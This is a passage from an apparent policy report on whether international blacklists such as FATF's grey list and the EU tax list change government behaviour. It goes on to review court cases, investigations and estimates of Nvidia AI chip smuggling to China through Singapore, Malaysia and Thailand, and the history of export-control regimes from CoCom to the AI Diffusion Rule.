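*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) has the best evidence on enforcement. FATF fixes the order of its evaluations at the start of each round and mostly repeats the previous round's order. The timing of a country's evaluation therefore has little to do with what is happening there, which makes it close to a natural experiment. The paper matches each country under evaluation with five others that were similar in income, population and earlier ratings but were not due for evaluation in the same period. It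 follows both groups from two years before the evaluation report to four years after it.

Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 per cent in the evaluated countries relative to the others. The researchers suggest that new rules may have helped banks and police spot laundering, or that FATF's attention may have pushed officials to use existing laws. The study measures the combined effect of evaluation and the threat of listing. It does not isolate the effect of listing itself, and FATF never listed many of the countries in the sample.

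A count of cases also leaves out how serious they were. A prosecutor under pressure to bring more cases can charge a street dealer with laundering the proceeds, which is far less work than investigating a network of shell companies.

Ratings follow a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, a country's average score for technical compliance rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the roughly three years between its evaluation and the follow-up report. Over the next seven years or so, with no assessment under way, it rose by only 0.07. Governments probably do reform less when they aren't being assessed, but the figures may exaggerate the difference. FATF revises its standards between rounds, so a country that kept improving could get the same score against stricter standards.

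### Malta and South Africa

It seems simpler to test the list's effect on individual countries. One could count a country's inspections, fines and prosecutions before and after it was listed and removed, and credit the list with any increase. FATF listed Malta in June 2021 and removed it a year later. It listed South Africa and Nigeria in February 2023 (decision reproduced in Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023*, 2023) and removed South Africa in October 2025.

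But FATF often asks for an increase. Nigeria's action plan, for example, required it to show that its specialist unit was passing more financial intelligence to other agencies. If a country has to raise a number before it can leave the list, the number will be higher in every country that has left, whether or not the extra activity did any good. The countries that failed to raise it are still on the list, so they don't appear among the successes.

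FATF also lists countries after a bad evaluation, often when enforcement is unusually weak, so some recovery would be likely even without a listing. A listing is also rarely the only pressure on a country. Malta had faced intense criticism since 2017, when a car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia, a journalist who had reported on corruption and money laundering there. In South Africa, a long judicial inquiry into corruption under the former president Jacob Zuma published its findings in 2022, a few months before the listing. The criticism in Malta and the inquiry in South Africa could each have led to more prosecutions without FATF.

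Malta was also listed so briefly that many of the penalties imposed that year must have come from inspections that began before the listing. A fine imposed in early 2022 may have resulted more from fear in 2020 that Malta would be listed than from the listing itself, and a simple comparison of penalties before and during the listing would count it in the wrong period.

Maslen reports that South Africa set up a Fusion Centre, which brings together the bodies that deal with financial crime, and budgeted 14 billion rand (about $740 million) for the agencies involved. That is a serious commitment for a government with many other demands on it, but its effect depends on what investigators do with the money.

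A fairer test would compare countries on either side of the threshold of 20 bad ratings for active review, since those with 19 should closely resemble those with 20. If enforcement rose only in the countries that reached the threshold, the review process would be the most likely cause. This comparison would need many countries near the threshold, so it could not show whether review was the cause in Malta or South Africa.

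### The crime itself

Fracassi and colleagues also looked for changes in the crimes that produce dirty money. If laundering became harder, drug dealing might become less profitable, which might show up in street prices or the number of users. They found no measurable change in the retail price of heroin or cocaine, in overdoses or in drug treatment. Recorded corruption, bribery, fraud and human trafficking did not measurably change either.

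This result is weak evidence that evaluation had no effect. Crime figures are poor, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise recorded crime while reducing actual crime. Launderers can also move their business to a laxer country, but that possibility makes the result more discouraging. If crime moved from evaluated countries to the comparison countries, the evaluated countries would look better than they should, yet the study still found no improvement.

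Evidence from trade records is more encouraging. When goods cross a border, both countries record their value. If the exporting country records $120 and the importing country $100, somebody may have lied to avoid import duty or to move money secretly. Bensassi and Raz (2022), in *Combatting money laundering*, found that such gaps fell by 18 per cent in a handful of African and Middle Eastern countries after the importing country adopted FATF's standards.

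The measured improvement did not last beyond the first year. Reform may have faded, smugglers may have adapted, or the effect may have continued but become hard to detect, because by 2020 every country in the sample had adopted the standards and there were none left to compare with. The researchers also point out that a launderer with a partner at each end can report the same false price in both countries and leave no gap. The fall may therefore reflect less cheating on import duty and no change in laundering. The study tests the effect of adopting the standards, not of being on a list.

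Terrorism is easier to count, but the findings point in opposite directions. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) summarises doctoral research on the number of attacks and casualties worldwide up to 2018. Terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after listing, and the association was statistically significant in seven of eight models. Morse reports that attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law against terrorist financing.

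Neither pattern shows causation. FATF tends to list countries that already have serious problems, which would make listing look harmful. Morse notes that governments that pass strong laws are often worried about terrorism and may also be hiring more police, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

### Compliance for show

To test compliance with FATF's standards, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as fictitious clients and asked firms to help them set up companies whose real owners nobody could trace. The standards require firms to identify such clients. According to Nershi, compliance was 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom, among the lowest rates anywhere. Both countries helped to found FATF, and neither has been on its grey list.

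Nershi found similar differences at cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers swap digital currency for ordinary money. Many countries have extended their money laundering rules to these exchanges. Nershi collected trading records directly from exchanges and looked for unusual clusters around certain thresholds, which may be a sign of customers avoiding checks. The results suggest that countries with the same law differ widely in how strictly they enforce it, and that FATF's evaluations do not capture these differences well.

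A country can fall short in this way unintentionally, but *Strategies to avoid blacklisting* (Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger, 2019) considers what happens when governments do it on purpose. The paper starts from a puzzle about FATF's old blacklist. The list named 15 jurisdictions in 2000 and 19 in 2001, then shrank until FATF removed the last one, Myanmar, in October 2006, even though money laundering had plainly not ended.

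Their explanation concerns suspicion reports, the notices that banks and other firms send to the authorities about possible laundering. FATF can't observe how hard a country is really trying, so in the model it counts these reports and blacklists any country with fewer than some threshold T. A country's payoff is then

−(c × SR) − (p × S),

where SR is the number of reports, c is the cost of each, S is the loss from being blacklisted, and p is 1 if SR is below T and 0 if it is above.

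FATF can't tell true reports from false ones, but true reports cost banks more. A bank that reports a real launderer may lose a rich customer and frighten away others who value their privacy, while reporting an innocent customer only requires filling in the form. Suppose a country must file 1,000 reports to avoid a blacklisting that would cost it 5,000, and each true report costs 10 and each false one costs 1. The country would rather be blacklisted than spend about 10,000 on true reports, but it can avoid both by filing false ones for about 1,000. If every country does this, none is blacklisted and laundering continues as before.

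A government can also make reports easier to produce by changing what counts as one. Ferwerda and colleagues identify six parts of the definition that it could adjust, such as how strong the suspicion has to be, whether attempted transactions count, and whether several linked transfers make one report or several. National figures already differ widely. In 2015 there were 0.29 suspicion reports per 1,000 people in Switzerland, 0.36 in Germany and 5.94 in the United Kingdom, while Poland recorded 748 reports of cash transactions per 1,000. In 2010 FATF compared Germany with the United Kingdom and decided that Germany had too few reports, but a comparison with Switzerland might have led to the opposite conclusion.

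The model simplifies FATF a good deal. Assessors rate many things besides the number of reports, so filing many worthless ones would not be enough to get a good evaluation. A list can also empty because countries actually reform, and FATF's current lists have not emptied. The model is best read as a warning about any review that relies on a number the reviewed country defines and produces itself. It is hard to catch a country manipulating such a number. *Do Countries Consistently Engage in Misinforming the International Community about Their Efforts* notes that the usual checks often can't tell deliberately misleading statistics from inaccurate ones.

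Uganda's record is harder to classify. FATF listed it in 2013, and over the next four years Uganda passed a series of laws and regulations and set up a financial intelligence authority. FATF removed it from the list in November 2017 and put it back in February 2020. The reforms may have been partly for show, but a poor country can also pass laws in good faith and then lack the trained people to apply them, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

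### What the European Union's tax list changed

The European Union runs its own review of foreign tax systems, and its selection method makes the effects unusually easy to study. In 2016 it scored about 160 countries and territories on their economic ties to the EU, their financial activity and their stability. It set a cutoff for each score and selected those that passed all three, apart from the least developed countries and a few others. Countries just inside and just outside the cutoffs were much alike, but only those inside faced a review. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?* (Collin 2020) compares these two groups, a method called regression discontinuity.

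The EU screened the selected countries in 2017 and asked those with problems to promise reforms. That December, it put about half of the selected countries on a grey list because they had promised reforms and about 15 per cent on a blacklist because they had not. Collin then estimated how selection had changed the selected countries' behaviour by about 2020.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of selection, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
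|---|---|---|
| Joining the Inclusive Framework | 70 to 100 | Yes, in most versions |
| Reviewed, with no harmful tax regime left | 68 to 100 | Yes |
| Average score on tax transparency | 20 to 48 | No |
| Average score on measures against profit shifting | 14 to 36 | No |

Countries negotiate international tax rules in the Inclusive Framework, whose members commit to a set of minimum standards. The effect on membership is very large, but it applies only to countries close to the cutoffs. Using a different method on all the selected countries, Collin estimates an average increase of 30 points, which would mean about 17 extra members and a forum roughly 15 per cent larger than without them.

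Membership began to rise in the summer of 2017, several months before the EU published any list. Even countries that the EU reviewed and did not list were 17 percentage points more likely to join than those it never selected. The difference was 34 points for grey-listed countries and 44 for blacklisted ones. These three groups were not chosen at random, so the increase from one to the next proves little, but a review backed by a threat clearly led governments to act before the EU had named anyone.

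The result for harmful tax regimes is weaker than it looks, because a country counted as a success only if it had been reviewed and had no harmful regime left. An unselected country with no harmful regime still counted as a failure if it had not been reviewed. Much of the measured effect therefore comes from selected countries being reviewed. When Collin looked separately at whether countries had abolished a harmful regime, the estimates were positive but mostly not statistically significant.

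The comparison relies on only 40 to 80 countries near the cutoffs, too few to detect anything but very large changes. An effect on the average scores would have had to be around 50 to 65 points to show up reliably. If selection had improved tax transparency by 30 points, which would be a big success, this study would probably have missed it. Selection had a much clearer effect on joining the forum than on tax policy, but the results don't show that it had no effect on policy.

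Collin suggests several reasons why the list might have had little effect. The EU's members were slow to agree on penalties, and some kept their own lists. The EU could give countries up to a year to keep a promise, whereas FATF may allow only three months at a time. The United States missed a deadline for exchanging bank account information and suffered no obvious consequence, and smaller countries must have noticed. Tax standards were also improving almost everywhere, partly because of pressure from other organisations, so the EU may have had less left to change.

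### Reviews without a list

FATF worked without a public blacklist for its first decade. Members reviewed one another's laws against a common set of recommendations, and Nershi writes that their policies converged to a high degree during the 1990s. The members were mostly rich countries that had chosen to join and had helped write the rules. Even so, Austria gave up one of its bank secrecy laws only after FATF threatened to expel the country.

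In the late 1990s, FATF and the G7 countries turned to non-members, first offering them technical assistance and other support. Many adopted the standards. The holdouts tended to be small countries with large financial sectors, which earned money from secrecy and stood to lose it by complying. FATF created the blacklist of 2000 for these holdouts.

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention still has no grey list. Its members, which include most of the world's rich countries, promise to prosecute their own companies for bribing officials abroad. Teams from other member countries examine how well each member keeps that promise and publish their findings. A bad report leads to embarrassment and further visits, but no formal warning to banks or investors.

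The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tested whether this affects companies, using surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam. Because few managers will admit to bribery if asked directly, the surveys gave them a list of activities and asked only how many their firm had engaged in. Some managers got a list that included bribery and others got the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of firms that paid bribes, without identifying any of them. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, bribery fell among firms from the convention's member countries relative to firms from elsewhere.

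That is an effect on behaviour, which most studies of FATF's lists cannot show. But the evidence comes from one host country, and national courts contributed to the effect. A German or American manager who reads that prosecutors at home are under pressure to act has a personal reason to be careful. Such reviews may achieve much less in a country where nobody expects the courts to follow up.

Peer review without a list can work among governments that broadly want the standard and can enforce it. A public list is good at getting reluctant governments to pass laws and join agreements, but it has a weaker record of getting them to enforce what they have signed.

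### Money, fear or help

Expected financial losses, unlike actual ones, can explain reforms that come before a listing, such as South Africa's amendment or the rush to join the Inclusive Framework in 2017. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have used the prospect of economic harm to press governments for reform, and how governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. A finance minister who wants stricter rules can tell reluctant colleagues that the alternative is financial isolation, whether or not that is true.

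Some countries do seem to have responded to financial pressure once they were on the list. In Morse's example of the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little after the grey-listing but fell steeply when FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then lobbied for reform. Turkey also lost bank lending, and FATF went further there, threatening to suspend the country's membership. Morse finds that the countries that depend most on cross-border banking complied fastest. Real losses could explain this, but fear of losses would explain it equally well, because the same countries had the most to lose.

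FATF's old blacklist harmed some countries' economies. Nershi compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries that FATF had not blacklisted, and found lower GDP per person over the following decade in a third of the cases. The poorer countries were virtually unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors suffered more. Threatening a country's access to finance is therefore a poor way to influence countries that depend little on it.

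For such countries, help probably matters more than threats, which can make a government want to comply but don't supply the staff. Fracassi and colleagues find that richer and larger countries comply better. Each doubling of GDP per person is associated with a score 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on the four-point scale. Good compliance needs trained supervisors, computer systems and investigators, which are harder for a small economy to afford. Maslen cites shortages of technical skill and training money among the reasons Senegal struggled to complete its action plan. Ghana and Mauritius left the list in 2021 after training or advising the firms that had to apply the rules.

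FATF's experience around 2000 suggests that assistance got countries to comply when they were willing but lacked the means, while the blacklist got those that profited from secrecy to comply. The division is rough, because a listing often brings offers of technical help, and countries that accept help know they may be listed if they fail. Separating the two effects would require giving some countries help without the threat of listing, which FATF has had no reason to do.

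## Court cases and estimates of chip diversion through third countries

Chip diversion is as hard to measure as money laundering, and governments have only been looking for it for a few years. The public record consists of some mostly American court cases, an unfinished investigation spanning several countries, and estimates that differ by a factor of five or more.

### American prosecutions

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

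Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas, led Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, to plead guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the H100's release price of $34,000, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips. Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* (2025) reported that agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the operation. Prosecutors accuse two other men of conspiring with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China. The Wire China reports that both men have pleaded not guilty.

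On the day officials announced the operation, the US government was preparing to allow exports to China of one of the chip models that the ring had smuggled. Whether a shipment counts as diversion depends on the rules in force at the time, so the amount of diversion can fall without better enforcement.

The largest alleged scheme became public in March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men involved with Super Micro, a server maker in San Jose, California. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to illegally ship "billions of dollars" worth of servers to China, according to The Washington Times (2026). One of the men was a fugitive. The alleged intermediary was a Southeast Asian company not named in the indictment. Bloomberg identified the company as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and listed the Chinese technology company Alibaba among the end customers, according to a Reuters report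 carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Alibaba said it had no business ties with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

Three other cases follow a similar pattern:

- In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips from California through Singapore and Malaysia, as described in investingLive's *DOJ charges two in California over illegal exports of Nvidia AI chips* (2025).
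- In March 2026 they charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).
- A Florida case is against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

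These five cases name 15 people, so they probably make up most of the government's total. American authorities investigated all five cases, and they can most easily charge people within their reach. All four Florida defendants, for example, lived in the United States. A reseller who does business only in Bangkok is much less likely to end up in an American court.

### Singapore's own case

Singapore opened its own investigation after an anonymous tip-off about servers on their way to Malaysia. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege executives of the Aperia group, a local technology business, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 about who would use the servers. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and seized about 1 million Singapore dollars from bank accounts.

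AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Singapore had charged five people and six companies by mid-November 2026. The latest defendant faces 41 charges over 917 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, they contained about 7,300 chips, more than the $160 million in the Texas case would have bought. Singapore has therefore charged people over a quantity of chips comparable to that in the American guilty plea, although it has a far smaller police force and did not write the export controls.

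The charges are for fraud and money laundering. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's prosecutors have to prove that someone lied in Singapore, so they could win every case without anyone establishing where the servers ended up.

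### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. Investigators want to know whether all those chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that the company imported more chips than it had put to use. Chips in storage could explain some of the difference.

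The US Department of Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Singapore's police and customs service had independently begun investigating the company in February 2025 over possible false declarations. They did not learn of the US investigation until about four months later, on 24 June, when American agents arrived for an inspection.

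Cooperation did not improve much afterwards. Servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to find out whether they had gone further. In July 2025 Singapore asked the American authorities for help getting information from Super Micro, and repeated the request several times from September. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the help it received as limited. Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the prime minister confirmed this publicly.

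In February 2026 Singapore's police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

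Malaysia's position is less clear. Its police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, but the home minister would not disclose whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026). On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry denied having cleared the company (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but Singapore says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". Singapore may have asked informally, or asked jurisdictions other than Malaysia.

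Neither Singapore nor the United States had announced charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026. On 23 November the Department of Commerce added it and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a significant risk of diversion but does not state that any took place.

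The United States blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary said many other departments had been pushing for a listing, while President Trump defended the commerce secretary as careful not to upset China. The delay therefore owed more to political choice than to ignorance, even in the country that most wants the controls.

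### How many chips reach China

Chips differ in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out this method. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most complete estimate. Indictments and investigative reporting describe diverted or missing chips totalling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the report estimates a higher true total, with a median of 660,000 and 90 per cent confidence that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

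That range is wide largely because of uncertainty about how much investigators miss. If all the documented chips really were smuggled, the median would mean that police and journalists had found almost half of all smuggled chips, and the top of the range would mean they had found less than a fifth. Almost half seems high for a trade that people try to hide, although hundreds of servers are harder to hide than a parcel. But part of the documented total comes from accusations that no court has tested, and if those fail, even the lower end of the range could be too high.

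For an earlier estimate, researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for listings of servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. From this the researchers inferred a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, or a seller may advertise chips it doesn't have, which would make the estimate too high. Large purchases arranged privately never appear on a marketplace, and missing them would make it too low.

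Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on police or sellers. Importers' and exporters' figures can be compared for gaps of the kind Bensassi and Raz studied in Africa and the Middle East. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, since smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs and less reason to hide them from China's. But countries also record goods in transit differently, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips. At the H100's release price, $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, which is substantial for one route but well below Epoch AI's median for all routes.

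### Smuggled chips, legal sales and Huawei

Epoch AI calculates that the documented smuggling equals about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Given that supply, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute on the median estimate, and from about a fifth to more than half across the full range of estimates.

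*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales of American AI chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate for diverted chips is only about 3 per cent of that total, but that many chips can supply a third of China's compute. The percentage of sales blocked is therefore a poor guide to how well the controls work.

Legal sales could exceed all this smuggling. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that American export rules would permit the sale of about 900,000 H200s to China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so these would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is of the maximum allowed, and Chinese companies may buy far fewer.

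China's own production is lower. The Hudson Institute quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The figures in the table count each B300 as about two and a half H100s.

| Chips | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the Texas guilty plea, at the H100's release price | October 2024 to May 2025 | About 4,700 |
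| Stock implied by Chinese online listings | December 2024 | About 100,000 |
| Smuggling documented in indictments and reporting | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 |
| All smuggling, estimated | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| China's legal purchases and own production | To the end of 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Huawei's production, forecast | 2026 | About 155,000 to 400,000 |
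| H200 sales that American rules would permit | From 2026 | About 900,000 |

Smuggling matters more when China has few other sources of advanced chips. If the United States lets Nvidia sell hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, tighter customs checks in Malaysia will make less difference to China's total supply. They would still matter for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company is not allowed to sell to China.

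### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Remote access leaves even less evidence than smuggling. Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally, so there are no court cases about it. Megaspeed's known customers include Alibaba, and its business would have been lawful if all the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold are available to rent. It reaches that figure by subtracting sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business, and the data centres set aside for leading American AI developers. The 9 million covers the whole rental market, of which Chinese customers rent an unknown share.

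Malaysia gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. It does not require data centres to disclose who uses them, but people in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. At 1,000 watts per H100, that half could power at most 700,000 chips. The real number must be much lower, since cooling also uses power and many of the servers have no AI chips. Even so, rented chips in this one country could add substantially to what China gets from smuggling.

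### What the authorities have to work with

Fewer figures are available for enforcement capacity than for chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice report that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Those cases cover many goods besides chips, and a few very large settlements could account for most of the increase. The number of inspectors per billion dollars' worth of chips would be more useful, but neither the joint statement nor Singapore's account of its investigation includes the number of inspectors.

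The Megaspeed case gives some idea of countries' capacity to investigate diversion. The American inspection in Singapore was voluntary. In November 2026, 19 months after the police began investigating, Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has required a permit to export American ones only since July 2025, so it may have no good records of what left before then. Singapore's investigators could not get the foreign records they needed, a problem that more staff would not have solved.

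### Large hubs or lax countries

Court cases are a poor measure of which countries leak most. Suppose a large hub imports 100,000 chips and loses 5 per cent of them to smugglers, and its police find 20 per cent of the lost chips. A small, lax country imports 10,000 chips, loses 40 per cent, and finds 2 per cent of those. The hub loses 5,000 chips and finds 1,000, while the small country loses 4,000 and finds 80. Court cases would then show more than twelve times as many smuggled chips in the hub, even though it lost only a quarter more and a chip imported by the small country was eight times as likely to leak.

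The real record could be misleading in the same way. American authorities brought most of the cases, and they look where American companies send the most chips. For example, the November 2026 rule named Brazil as a diversion risk, but none of the cases described above involves Brazil. Brazil may have little smuggling, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Singapore's prosecutions make it look worse than a country that has never investigated chip diversion.

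Still, the cases give some support to the view that chips tend to leak through hubs. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Hong Kong appear repeatedly. All have busy ports, large data centres or many trading companies, and a big order attracts less attention there. Singapore is hardly the least diligent country, since it investigated on its own initiative and has charged five people, but smugglers allegedly used it anyway. A minister told its parliament in February 2025 that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne, so smugglers may be drawn more by its companies and reputation than by its data centres.

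Laxity seems to matter more in the choice between hubs. The servers in the Singapore case went on to Malaysia, which at the time required no permit to import or re-export the chips. But Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly, with approved investment rising from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Malaysia's record therefore doesn't show whether chips went there because of its lax rules or its large data centre market.

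Chips probably leak mainly through the largest hubs and, among those, more through the ones with weaker checks. Countries with the weakest checks in the world matter little if they have no plausible use for thousands of chips. Researchers could test this by comparing each country's estimated losses with its share of chip imports, which Epoch AI began estimating from customs records in October 2026. If the hubs lose no more chips than their imports would predict, size is the main explanation. If Malaysia loses far more than Singapore per chip imported, weak enforcement matters too.

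## Rules governments have used to tighten control in third countries

If weak checks in the hubs cause part of the leakage, governments have to get the hubs to check more or enforce the controls without relying on them. The United States and its allies have tried both since 1949, using vetoes, quotas, easier licences for trusted partners and American law applied abroad. Since November 2026, the United States has also had its own list of five countries it considers diversion risks.

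### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. By the end of the Cold War, its 17 members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Delegates met privately in Paris and decided unanimously which goods to restrict. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item to the East had to ask the others for an exception, and one objection could stop the sale.

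Enforcement was much looser. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Each government wrote CoCom's lists into its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own smugglers, so a Soviet buyer could look for the member whose officials read applications least carefully.

Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped machines for milling submarine propellers to a Leningrad shipyard, with control systems from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. It had told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. The sale became public in 1987, and the following year the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary from the American market for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more staff to check them. Losing access to a large market can evidently improve a lax member's enforcement, at least when that member is a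 close ally that has just been embarrassed.

CoCom members disagreed about how much to restrict because the restrictions cost them different amounts. The United States sold little to the Soviet bloc, while Western European companies had customers there. In 1957 Britain stopped applying CoCom's stricter rules for China, and others followed. But the United States also became one of the heaviest users of exceptions during the détente of the 1970s.

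Neutral countries outside CoCom could legally buy a machine and resell it. In the 1980s the United States offered such countries easier licensing if they controlled re-exports to a standard similar to CoCom's. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were among those that cooperated. The offer was a conditional reward of the kind the theory recommends, with market access in place of money.

CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, has 42 members, including Russia. Members still agree by consensus on a common list of controlled goods, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. If a member approves a sale that another recently refused, it is expected only to tell the rest, and only for certain goods. China, Taiwan and the five countries on the American list are not members.

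Russia is a member of the group, and agreeing on new controls has been very hard since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have instead adopted matching national controls outside the group. In September 2024 BIS introduced an exception that waives its licence requirement for some quantum and chipmaking items when the destination country has equivalent controls. The exception did not cover AI chips, but it revived the bargain offered to neutral countries in the 1980s.

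### American law applied abroad

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control foreign-made items without another government's agreement. According to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2024), each version of the rule sets two conditions, one on the product and one on its destination, use or user. A foreign-made item that meets both needs an American licence.

For example, a processor that TSMC makes with American software and machinery fits the product description. If the buyer is in a country the rule covers, the sale needs a licence from BIS even if Taiwanese law allows it.

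The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration gave up within months. By contrast, when BIS widened the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC could not easily have replaced its American tools, so losing access to them would have hurt it far more than losing one customer.

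In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its *AI Diffusion Rule* to extend the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this extension when it scrapped most of the rest of the *AI Diffusion Rule* in 2026. The extension matters for third countries because a server often travels from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without passing through the United States.

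American officials need a foreign government's permission to inspect a company on its territory. In October 2022 BIS tried to pressure governments that withheld permission. If a government blocked an inspection for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder. If the government kept blocking the inspection for another 60 days, BIS would move the company to the Entity List.

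China began allowing inspections that had stalled for years, and in December 2022 BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List at about the same time. This is among the most encouraging episodes in the record. BIS told governments what it wanted, set a deadline and removed companies once they had passed inspection. However, BIS was asking for access, which governments can grant much more easily than they can enforce controls well.

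### Caps and trusted operators

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control chips in third countries. It divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limit on chips for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | A cap for each country, with looser terms for approved operators |
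| Bottom | China and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences almost always refused |

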